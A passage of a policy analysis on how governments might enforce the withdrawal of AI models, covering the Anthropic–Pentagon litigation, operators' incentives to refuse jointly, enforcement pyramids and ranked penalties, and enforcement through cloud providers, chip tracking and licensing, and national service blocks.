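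Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had appeared by early December. Until one does, contractors must remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon work when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

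### Who came to Anthropic's side

The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, retired military officers, former national-security officials, civil-liberties groups, investors and Catholic theologians. Rozenshtein, the law professor who later analysed the June letter, also filed one. In the California case, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) filed jointly with the libertarian Cato Institute and the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. The Pentagon also had some outside support, including from a Trump-aligned think tank that opposed the rehearing in November.

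Rival developers offered less support. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in Washington, but in their personal capacities. Four technology trade associations also filed a joint brief there. The docket for March lists no competing developer of leading models under its own name, though some may have preferred to let a trade association speak for them. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

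The regime-change game would have predicted that Anthropic would stand alone. The Pentagon needed only one or two capable suppliers, so a refusal could succeed only if nearly all such suppliers refused. If success required 90% of them, a company would refuse only if it stood to gain more than nine times what it could lose. However, OpenAI may have found the terms acceptable rather than been afraid to refuse them, and a single episode isn't enough to tell which.

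Anthropic's experience may still change what other companies expect. It told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with their worries. Yet it listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But Lin's injunction had blocked the most damaging measures, and few companies could pay for two federal lawsuits while their customers reconsidered, so a company that looked only at this result might wrongly conclude that it could afford to oppose the government.

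The Washington ruling also gives other suppliers a stake in the case. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the statute against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Any developer with a usage policy could be affected. Anthropic sought a rehearing partly on these grounds, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

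### Why competitors may prefer to stand aside

A company has little reason to defend a rival whose customers it expects to win. Because the government had punished Anthropic, one of the company's partners, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The court record does not identify the competitor.

The threshold model can include this rivalry. Suppose an operator that complies gains g in new customers if the refusers fail and have to shut down. An unsuccessful refuser then loses c and misses out on g, so the threshold becomes b / (b + c + g). With b and c at 1, adding a g of 2 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25. Tripling the penalty would lower it by the same amount, but rivalry does so at no expense to the government.

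But rivalry discourages resistance mainly when an order covers one company. If an order covers all of them, an operator that switches off may lose its customers to those that refuse. Those customers increase b, the reward for a successful refusal. With b at 3 and c at 1, the threshold rises to 0.75. A government that acts against the whole industry therefore has to convince each company that its competitors are switching off too. Otherwise even operators willing to comply may refuse, because they fear complying alone.

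The companies also differ in what they could lose. A cloud company with large defence contracts may be less able to withstand a dispute with the Pentagon than a developer that sells mainly to consumers. Only some developers have usage policies that conflict with what the government wants. Each may also suspect that the others are negotiating privately. Anthropic was exchanging draft contracts with the Pentagon until 4 March, so a rival that had publicly joined its refusal could have been left refusing alone a day later.

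These differences weaken an alliance but don't rule one out. The trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process. If an order threatened every company's ability to set terms for its products, or to get a hearing before losing its market, companies could care more about that threat than about winning one rival's customers.

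### Lawful alliances and joint evasion

Companies can legally work together to file briefs, fund a legal challenge, lobby legislators and publish common safety tests. In the United States, the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s, generally protects competitors from antitrust liability when they petition the government together, unless the petition is a sham. Each company may also decide on its own not to sell to the Pentagon on the terms offered.

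An agreement not to sell carries more legal risk. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington defence lawyers who had jointly refused court-appointed cases until the city paid them more. AI companies that agreed to reject the "any lawful use" clause could argue that they were defending a safety principle rather than a price. That argument might succeed, but their lawyers would have good reason to advise against testing it in court. Antitrust law therefore makes it harder for companies to jointly refuse terms that each could lawfully refuse alone.

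Concerted evasion begins when operators agree to break an order secretly. They might continue a forbidden service under another name, hold copies for one another or mislead inspectors. Under the export-control law the government used in June, wilfully conspiring to break the rules carries the same maximum sentence as breaking them. The law should treat concealment more severely than open joint refusal, because otherwise operators that have decided to disobey will have little reason to do so openly.

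A court challenge also avoids the main difficulty in the regime-change game, because the ruling doesn't depend on how many companies refused. Anthropic won in California with no other developer as co-plaintiff. Its rivals would benefit from the precedent without paying for it, so they may leave the next lawsuit to someone else too, but a lawsuit needs only one willing company.

The weak point of court challenges is their speed. Anthropic got its first injunction in 17 days but waited 200 days for the ruling in Washington. If an operator obeyed an order for 200 days while it argued its case, and gave up $33.4 million in profit each day, it would lose about $6.7 billion even if it won. A government that wants operators to challenge orders in court rather than resist in secret should make sure they get a decision much sooner.

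## The order and pace of enforcement

Joint refusal protects operators because a government can penalise only a few of them at a time. The government still chooses whom to penalise, which measure to try first and how much warning to give. If it chooses well, it may need fewer investigators and fewer penalties.

### The enforcement pyramid

Regulators and scholars have long disagreed about whether companies obey only under threat or respond better to persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, recommend that a regulator begin with persuasion, take a harsher step each time the company refuses, and step back down once it complies. They draw the steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the wide base. In their example the steps are persuasion, a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and permanent loss of the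 licence.

The case for starting gently comes partly from Braithwaite's fieldwork in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. Managers there wanted profits, but many also wanted to obey the law and do their jobs well, and inspectors who treated them as cheats lost their goodwill. Friendly inspectors also learned more, because mine safety directors would take them aside and point out hazards that head office had refused to pay to fix. Safety staff at an AI company might be similarly frank with officials who came to ask questions, but probably not with officials who began by threatening prosecution.

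Persuasion alone fails with a company that cares mainly about money. Ayres and Braithwaite cite work by Langbein and Kerwin showing that a company can gain by holding out even when compliance is cheap, because bargaining postpones the cost and may reduce it. Escalation removes that gain by making delay expensive.

A pyramid for AI operators might look like this:

| Step | Measure | Reason to go further |
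|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information request and technical talks | The answers are incomplete, or they confirm a danger |
| 2 | Written warning that names a safeguard and a deadline | The deadline passes without a working safeguard |
| 3 | Restriction on one function or group of users | The operator ignores it, or the danger remains |
| 4 | Suspension, with conditions for return | The operator keeps the model running or cannot meet the conditions |
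| 5 | Shutdown order that permanently withdraws the model | None |

Ayres and Braithwaite rank fines well below suspension because a fine is easier for a company to bear. That order suits AI poorly because a company can pay a fine and leave a dangerous model running. Fines work better as the penalty for disobeying any of the steps. The EU's structured dialogue belongs at the bottom of this pyramid. The 90-minute demand in June 2026 went almost straight to the fourth step.

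Easing penalties matters as much as escalating them. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest shortening a company's punishment if it cooperates in carrying it out, much as a plea bargain does. A government could end a suspension sooner for an operator that lets outside testers in on the first day. This would give the operator a reason to cooperate, and its cooperation would make the suspension cheaper to enforce.

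The theory's most surprising claim is that a severe final step lets regulators settle more cases by persuasion, but the evidence for it is thin. In a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, Braithwaite and his colleagues found a group that had enormous powers, such as closing a business, but hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than the others. Braithwaite later narrowed the claim in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, after research on political uprisings found that the option of violence can make a movement less effective. A shutdown order is very different from armed struggle, but it would be unwise to assume that a harsher final step always helps.

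### When gradual steps fail

Moving up the pyramid one step at a time is slow. The EU AI Act allows 15 working days for correcting a dangerous system. If an operator had that long to respond at each of the five steps, it could keep its model running for 15 weeks. This delay may be acceptable for a model that gives biased answers about job applicants, but it makes no sense for one that helps people build weapons, even if the developer is cooperative.

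In such cases the government should start with a short suspension and then move to milder measures. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a flaw will cause $10 billion of damage during two weeks of talks, which makes the expected damage $500 million. If the model earns $33.4 million a day in profit, as in the earlier example, suspending it for two weeks costs the operator about $468 million. On these invented figures suspension is barely worthwhile, and including customers' losses could reverse the result. Officials will seldom know the probability this precisely, so they should have to justify the suspension again within days.

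A regulator may also have a final step that nobody believes it will use. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of an agency whose only effective power is to take a television station off the air. That penalty is too drastic for ordinary offences, so the station can safely ignore the threat. A threat to shut down a model that hospitals had used for two years would be hard to believe for the same reason, unless the government also had milder measures it was clearly willing to use.

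Some regulators bluff. Keith Hawkins found in the 1980s that British water-pollution inspectors hinted at terrible consequences of prosecution, although the fines were tiny. This can work for years, but a company willing to go to court can expose the bluff in one case. Even an agency with real powers may lose the first time it uses them. A government planning its first AI shutdown should therefore choose a case with strong evidence, even if it involves a less important operator.

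Persuasion is also a poor first step with a company that does not expect to deal with the regulator again, as may be the case for a small business running a downloaded model. Regulators whom Braithwaite interviewed said that a few owners would rather lose their business than obey. Fines do little to deter such owners, so the government needs a measure that physically stops the system.

### Penalising operators in a published order

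The pyramid covers how to deal with one operator, but a government facing ten must also decide where to use its limited capacity. Mark Kleiman, an American crime-policy scholar, proposed concentrating penalties on a few offenders until they comply and then moving on to the next few. He called this dynamic concentration.

Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, gives the example of a car park where a thousand commuters each choose between paying $10 a day to park legally and risking a $30 ticket in spaces meant for shoppers. One attendant can write 100 tickets a day. If everyone parks illegally, each commuter has a 10% chance of a ticket, and the expected fine of $3 is cheaper than paying $10. If almost everyone parks legally, the few who don't are sure to get a ticket. Either situation can therefore last indefinitely with the same attendant and the same fine. The threshold is 300 illegal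 parkers, because below that number the expected fine exceeds $10.

The attendant can reach that point by always starting at the front of the car park. The first 100 cars get a ticket every day, and their owners soon pay for parking or leave. The attendant can then use the spare tickets on the cars behind them. Announcing the plan speeds this up, since commuters do not have to learn of it by getting tickets.

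The same method works on the ten operators, assuming for now that the government can reach all of them, including the host abroad and the one it has not identified. The government can penalise three at once, and each operator complies only if its chance of a penalty is at least one half. An operator that earns $10 million a day from the model would have this threshold if the fine were $20 million a day. If all ten refuse and the government chooses three at random, each has a 30% chance of a penalty, so all ten may go on refusing.

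Now suppose the government publishes a ranking and promises to penalise the three highest-ranked operators that are still refusing.

| Operators still refusing | Chance of a penalty under random choice | Chance for the top three on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 100% |
| 7 | 43% | 100% |
| 4 | 75% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The first three comply because each would otherwise be certain to be fined. The government can then threaten the next three. Once only four operators are left, even choosing three at random gives each a 75% chance of a fine, so the government no longer needs the ranking. If all the operators can follow this reasoning, they may comply on the first day, and the government would not have to fine anyone. Without a ranking, the government would need to be able to fine five operators at once, though only until enough had complied.

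Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, find that concentrated penalties can tip a group into compliance with less punishment than random penalties would require, especially after a warning. Their results come from game theory and simulations. Operators could also defeat the scheme in ways that commuters probably could not.

The ten operators could agree to share the fines. Three fines total $60 million a day, or $6 million each, which is less than the $10 million each operator earns. Each would then face the same expected fine as under random enforcement. The pact would be hard to keep secret and might itself be a crime, and managers cannot share a prison sentence the way companies can share a fine. Still, a ranking, like unequal offers, works by dividing operators that would do better by cooperating, so a government that relies on one should watch for payments among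 them.

The top three could also refuse and go to court. If the government's lawyers spend 200 days on those three cases, the other seven have little to fear in the meantime. So the list works only if the government can impose penalties quickly, or if fines build up during the case and the operators expect to lose. If a government publishes a list and then fails to act on it, operators will be less likely to believe its next threat. Kleiman warns that one agency's bluff can damage the credibility of others.

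In theory, almost any ranking will work, even an arbitrary one, as long as operators can tell when their turn is coming. Courts will be more demanding, and a ranking by number of users or severity of the danger would be easier to defend than one that put the president's critics first.

### Trials on gangs and probationers

No government has tried a published ranking on AI operators, but police and courts have tested related ideas. In focused deterrence, officials identify a small group of offenders, often a gang, and tell its members in person what will happen if the violence continues. In Boston in the 1990s, officials warned gangs that a killing by any member would bring every available penalty on the whole gang. They also offered help to members who wanted to leave.

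*Focused Deterrence Strategies and Crime Control* (Braga, Weisburd and Turchan, 2018) reviewed 24 evaluations of focused deterrence programmes and found a noteworthy reduction in crime, though the more rigorous studies found smaller effects. None of the 24 assigned the programme at random, so places that adopted it may have differed from the comparison places. A later review by the same researchers, *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, adds randomised trials and, as its title indicates, still supports the approach. Because the programmes combined threats with social services and community pressure, these results do not show how much the threats alone reduced crime.

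Hawaii's HOPE programme is a closer test of quick and certain penalties. Judge Steven Alm started it in 2004 with a few dozen people on probation. He warned them that every failed drug test or missed appointment would bring a short jail stay almost immediately. As violations fell, he expanded the programme. Angela Hawken and Kleiman then ran a randomised trial with 493 probationers. After a year, police had arrested 21% of those in HOPE for a new crime, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation.

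These results did not hold up in a larger randomised trial. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues tested the programme at four sites, in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, and reported in 2016 that it did not reduce arrests overall. The sites had mostly run the programme as intended, so poor execution does not easily explain the result. Ordinary probation may have been better at these sites than in Honolulu, or the programme's success there may have depended on Alm himself. The larger trial deserves more weight than the first, and a government should not expect quick and certain penalties to work everywhere.

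Companies differ from probationers in ways that both help and hurt this approach. Kleiman favours swift punishment partly because many offenders are impulsive and think little about the distant future. A large AI company has lawyers who study every letter from the government, so a warning will reach the right people and a penalty a year away will still matter to the company. But those lawyers can also delay the penalty, whereas Alm could send someone to jail within days. Ten companies can also coordinate far more easily than a thousand commuters.

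The most transferable lesson is probably that people respond to the enforcement they know about. *Using Computer Models to Predict Prevention Policy Outcomes* describes special drink-driving patrols in Stockton, California, that made arrest almost ten times as likely. Alcohol-related crashes fell after the news media reported the higher risk. They rose again when the publicity faded, even though drivers were still more likely to be arrested than before the patrols. The paper mills that cleaned up after a neighbour's fine suggest that companies also watch what happens to others. A government should therefore publish each penalty and each successful return to the market, especially to reach small operators that don't follow the regulator closely.

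### All at once or one after another

The ranking example left out the customers who switch to the remaining operators when their own operator complies. Suppose each operator again starts with 100 customers and earns $10 million a day from them. After three comply, the remaining seven have about 143 customers each and earn $14.3 million a day. A fine of $20 million, if it is certain to be imposed, is still enough to persuade the next three to comply. But the last four would then have 250 customers each and earn $25 million a day, so they would rather pay the fine.

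Successive orders can therefore fail against the last few operators, even after earlier orders have worked. This is less likely if operators lack the chips to serve the extra customers. If each could take on only 50% more customers, the last four would earn $15 million each, and a fine they were certain to face would still deter them. A fine set at twice the profit from the model would also solve the problem, because it would grow with the number of customers.

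Sending every order on the same day avoids most of this. No operator loses customers to a rival that has not yet received an order, and none can use a competitor's shutdown as a signal to move its own copy. Letters take little work to send, but investigations and court cases use up the government's capacity, so it can send all ten operators a stop order at once and publish the sequence in which it will penalise those that refuse.

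Issuing shutdown orders in stages is better when officials are unsure what a shutdown will break. If the first order overloads the substitute model or stops a hospital's software, they can correct the plan before issuing the second. They can also abandon the plan if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. Staging is most useful when many essential services depend on the model and the danger is growing slowly. If the danger is urgent, officials have to order every operator to act at once and accept that any mistake will affect them all.

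### Notice or surprise

Advance notice gives users time to test a substitute and gives the operator time to find a narrower way to comply. Anthropic did not have that time in June. But operators and customers who want to keep the model can also use the notice period to prepare for the ban.

Chinese companies have used notice periods to stockpile computer chips. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department restricted the supply of foreign-made chips to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, but allowed 120 days for chips already in production. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, kept supplying Huawei until mid-September, and Huawei built up a stock. The notice softened the restriction for one of Huawei's main businesses. Later in September one of its chairmen said it had enough chips for its business customers, such as those buying network equipment, but was still looking for a source of phone chips.

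Buyers can start stockpiling before a restriction is officially announced. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips because they feared tighter controls. About $1 billion was for chips to be delivered that year and the rest for delivery in 2024. In October the US Commerce Department published new rules that covered these chips and were due to take effect after 30 days. Six days later, it told Nvidia that the rules applied immediately. Buyers kept the chips they had received, but later deliveries needed a licence.

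Advance notice of a restriction is more dangerous for model weights than for chips. Chips take months to manufacture and then have to be shipped, whereas anyone who already has access to the weights may be able to copy them within hours. A week's notice could be enough for every operator that intends to cheat to make a copy. Customers who only use a model through an app or API cannot stockpile it, though they could save large numbers of its answers to help train another model. The risk therefore depends mainly on how many people have access to the weights.

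A government can reduce this risk by banning copying before it requires the shutdown. An immediate order could forbid operators from copying or transferring the weights or taking on new customers, and require them to list their existing copies. The shutdown could follow a few weeks later for hospitals and other essential users, and sooner for everyone else. Honest operators would lose little from the immediate order. A dishonest operator could still make a secret copy, but it would have to break the order to do so, and investigators could check its list.

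Governments can't always take operators by surprise. Congress debates a bill in public for months, so operators that fear a permanent ban, such as the one Sanders and Casar propose for superintelligence, could copy their systems long before it becomes law. An agency that already has the power to issue an order can act without warning, though this will seem less fair. It can make the process seem fairer by publishing its tests and penalties well in advance and keeping only the date of a particular order secret, so that operators know what would lead to a shutdown but not when to start copying.

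| Choice | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Begin with persuasion and escalate | Harm would develop slowly, the operator expects to deal with the regulator again, and officials can credibly go further |
| Begin with a suspension | Harm could be fast and irreversible, and a short interruption would do limited damage |
| Penalise at random | The government has enough capacity to make refusal risky for everyone, or few operators are still refusing |
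| Penalise in a published order | Capacity is small, penalties are quick, and operators believe the list and do not share the fines |
| Send all orders at once | Customers can easily switch between operators, or operators could use a delay to move or hide copies |
| Send orders one after another | Officials are unsure of the side effects, the danger is not urgent, and the remaining operators cannot absorb many customers |
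| Give notice of the shutdown | Essential services depend on the model, and few people can reach the weights |
| Act by surprise | Many people could copy the weights, or attackers already know the weakness, and users have a working substitute |

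## Acting through clouds, chip makers, app stores and networks

Penalties do little against a hosting company abroad, or against an operator that would rather pay than switch off its system. But the operator still has to buy or rent chips, and it usually reaches its users through app stores and internet providers. A government that can't make the operator stop may be able to order one of these companies to stop serving it.

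Intermediaries differ in what they can stop. A cloud company can shut down the machines a model runs on, which stops that copy for users everywhere. A chip maker can refuse to supply new hardware, and might one day be able to disable hardware it has already sold. An app store or internet provider can only make a model harder to access from one country while it keeps running elsewhere. None of them can easily stop a copy running on someone's own machine.

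### Cutting off a cloud customer

The idea of enforcing AI rules through cloud companies comes largely from Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They compare these companies with banks, which must check who their customers are, keep records and stop illicit payments. Under their proposal, cloud companies would protect the models on their machines from theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify what the largest customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. They focus mainly on the most capable models, which need enormous numbers of chips to train. A withdrawn model needs far fewer chips to keep running, so it is harder to find.

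Suppose a business rents chips from a domestic cloud company and keeps running a model after the government has withdrawn it. The cloud company first has to identify the customer. It already has a name, billing address, payment details and login locations, but Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of this. They suggest using the checks banks apply to high-risk customers, which include investigating who ultimately owns the business. A cloud company can afford these checks for the few customers that rent enough chips to train a leading model. Checking everyone who rents enough to run a small model would be much more expensive.

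The company then has to show that this customer is running the forbidden model, which is the hardest step. If the cloud company resells the model itself, as AWS does on Bedrock, it already knows. If the customer has rented bare machines and installed the model on them, the cloud company can see how busy the chips are, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them, but normally not the customer's code or data. It may be able to tell from these measurements that the customer is running a large AI model, but not which one. In 2024, Heim and colleagues rated closing an account as highly feasible, but found that a cloud company could not cut off a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

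Even sorting workloads into broad types produces errors. Researchers have trained a program that uses such measurements to distinguish ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy, but they had mostly run the workloads themselves. Real customers' workloads would be more varied, and some customers would disguise theirs. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 customers, ten of whom run the forbidden model, and a test that is right about each customer 95% of the time. The test would catch nine or ten of the ten but would also flag about 500 others, so only about one flag in fifty would be correct. It could help the company decide whom to question, but it would be far too inaccurate for deciding whom to cut off.

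Better evidence may come from business records. A developer knows which companies it has licensed to run its model, and a business that sells access to a model usually advertises it. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit after newspapers reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it had relied on its business records and had not looked at the customer's content.

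Some recent chips have a sealed area that can produce a signed statement of what software is running, without revealing the customer's data. A customer might eventually be able to use this statement to prove that its model is permitted, though Heim and colleagues noted that nobody had fully tested such methods in commercial use. An operator with something to hide would also decline to provide the proof, unless the law made it a condition of renting the chips.

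Once the cloud company has its evidence, suspending the customer is technically easy. It can stop one workload, reduce the number of chips the customer can use or close the account. If it can't tell which machines run the model, it may close the whole account to be safe, even if the account also runs the customer's payroll and email. That could put the customer out of business, a much larger loss than the fees the cloud company would give up.

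Microsoft's treatment of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, suggests that cloud companies will be cautious even when that harms their customers. The EU imposed sanctions on Nayara in July 2025, and within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. A law on cloud cut-offs should give customers a similarly quick way to object, and let them retrieve data unrelated to the model.

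Finally, the cloud company has to keep the customer from coming back under another name, and other cloud companies have to refuse it too. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American right, for failing to remove violent posts. Parler was back online with another host about five weeks later. An AI operator might take longer to return because it needs scarce chips as well as ordinary servers, but one company's refusal is unlikely to stop it for good.

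Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies share information to catch customers who divide their work among several of them. This would make suspensions more effective, but a customer that one company wrongly flagged could lose access to all of them. Heim and colleagues also want countries to coordinate, since customers would otherwise move to wherever the rules are weakest.

Cloud companies may not want to enforce the rules. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, and Heim and colleagues think such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They propose outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and perhaps licences for cloud companies. In June 2026 Amazon's chief executive told officials about the jailbreak despite the company's investment, but AWS switched off Fable 5 at Anthropic's request. No cloud company is yet known to have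 shut down a leading developer that wanted to keep running.

Governments would also need a legal basis. Heim and colleagues concluded that the United States would need new powers before it could use cloud companies to halt a model's deployment. California's proposed shutdown system would also involve cloud companies.

### Knowing the customer's customer

The United States has recently gone much further in making companies identify who uses their chips, though for a different purpose. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, so they rented them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, as companies built data centres there to supply computing power to China.

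In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers. Critics said this would intrude on privacy and put American companies at a disadvantage. The rule Commerce issued in November 2026 instead restricts chip exports. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

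The limit is 12 million units of what Commerce calls total processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. For comparison, Heim and colleagues estimated that training a model large enough for the 2023 reporting rules would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. The limit is low enough to affect data centres that only run models for customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Biden administration's earlier rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence.

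The rule also applies to the data centres, including those that American companies operate abroad. It took effect on 19 November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Data centres that already provide this much computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. It is unclear exactly which existing arrangements qualify for the delay.

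A data centre might rent its chips to a Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese one, so suppliers have to learn about their customers' customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give suppliers access to this information. Under the rule, they can't protect themselves by not asking. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre refuses to provide the information, Commerce will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

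Commerce may not have the power to do all this. It advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that export controls do not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which WilmerHale notes has not become law. Commerce nevertheless maintains that renting out chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023. The National Law Review expects this to surprise many of the companies that did it.

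The new rule depends on who uses the chips, regardless of which model they run, so a Singaporean operator could run a withdrawn American model for customers in Singapore without breaking it. But the rule also provides for letters to individual companies, like the one Anthropic received in June. Officials could use such letters to stop new chips from reaching a foreign host that ignored a withdrawal order. The host could still run the model on chips it already had, so this would limit how many customers it could take on but would not end the service.

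### Chips that report their location

Customer records can't show whether chips stayed where the buyer said they would. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China within three months. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that a smuggled shipment may contain anywhere from a handful of chips to 10,000.

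One proposed remedy is to have the chip prove its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip returns a reply that only it could have signed, and the server times the round trip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away.

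A late reply is much weaker evidence, because the chip may have moved or the network may have been busy. Officials would need several servers and repeated tests before they accused anyone, and somebody would still have to visit the data centre if the replies stopped. The method could help a government find out where a foreign host gets its chips, but it can't show which model a chip is running, so it can't confirm that the host has switched off a particular model.

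Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that this version did not force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown. But according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the House committee on China said the bill would require location verification.

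Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Congress still had to pass the defence act, as it has every year for half a century. The Trump administration had discussed the bill with lawmakers but had not endorsed it by mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

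An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that tracking was untested and might be technically impossible. That objection became harder to maintain on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for US government audits. The requirement applies to neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Software that a customer must keep running may be less reliable than a mechanism built into the chip.

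### Chips that need a licence to run

A location check only gives officials information. The Center for a New American Security proposed chips with renewable licences. If a foreign host using these chips refused to withdraw a model, officials could also stop the host by not renewing the licences.

The length of the licence determines how quickly officials can shut down a host's chips by refusing to renew. If each chip needs a new licence every 30 days and the renewal dates are evenly spread, half of the host's chips will be off 15 days after officials stop renewing, and all of them after 30. Daily licences would stop the host within a day, but a one-day failure of the renewal system would shut down every customer that depended on it.

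Like closing a cloud account, letting chip licences lapse can also stop work unrelated to the withdrawn model. A host with 1,000 chips may use only 50 of them for that model. If officials don't know which 50, they can stop the model only by letting all 1,000 licences lapse. The threat of losing its other customers might persuade the host to remove the model.

A licensing scheme would also take years to become effective. The many chips already in use would not need licences, and Axios reports that the centre itself says countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate to build the mechanism into every such chip. No licensing requirement appears in the published accounts of the Chip Security Act.

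Nvidia objects mainly on security grounds. In August 2025 its chief security officer wrote that kill switches and backdoors in chips would be a gift to hackers. This is a serious objection to operating licences, which must include a way to stop the chip. It is weaker against location checks, because an attacker who learned a chip's location still could not turn it off. Congress could therefore require the checks without the licences, and have independent experts examine the design.

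Foreign buyers may suspect that a chip that reports its location can do more than that. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chip could be tracked and shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied. European governments that saw Washington cut off Fable 5 for foreigners have a similar reason to worry. One answer would be to require the buyer's government to agree before anyone could stop renewing a licence. That would reassure allies, but it would make the licences useless against a host whose government protected it.

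The makers also fear losing sales to competitors whose chips have no such controls. Nvidia has already told investors to expect no revenue from China, Eastland reported, so it would lose few sales there because of tracking. The risk is greater in countries that can choose between American and Chinese suppliers. But chips with tracking might be easier to sell to countries such as Malaysia and Brazil if Commerce approved licences for them more readily. Commerce now requires licences for those countries because it fears that buyers will divert the chips.

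### Blocking a service in one country

Most governments have no large cloud company or chip maker they can give orders to. They can still try to stop their residents from using an AI service, and several have.

| Block | Legal ground | Who cut off access | Operator's response | Duration | Terms of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | Privacy law | OpenAI itself | Blocked Italian users, then negotiated | About four weeks | Clearer privacy notices, a right to object, age checks |
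| Italy, DeepSeek, 2025 | Privacy law | App stores, in part | Said that EU law did not apply to it | No end date in the order | None agreed at the time of the order |
| South Korea, DeepSeek, 2025 | Privacy law | App stores, for new downloads | Admitted shortcomings and cooperated | 72 days | Changes to its privacy policy and data transfers |
| Germany, DeepSeek, 2025 | Privacy law, through a notice of illegal content | Nobody was ordered to | Did not make the changes requested | No fixed period | Lawful data transfers |
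| Indonesia, Grok, 2026 | Rules on prohibited online content | Internet providers | Limited its image tools | About three weeks | Written commitments, under supervision |
| Malaysia, Grok, 2026 | Communications law on obscene content | Internet providers | Limited its image tools | 12 days | New safeguards, with continued monitoring |

Italy did not need an intermediary in 2023 because OpenAI itself blocked connections from the country. On 11 April, the Italian privacy authority published a list of changes that would let ChatGPT return. OpenAI made enough of them to restore the service on 28 April. Like Anthropic in June 2026, OpenAI had other business to protect and a clear interest in returning.

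When Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it used personal data, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January 2025. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but removing an app from a store does not delete it from phones where it is already installed.

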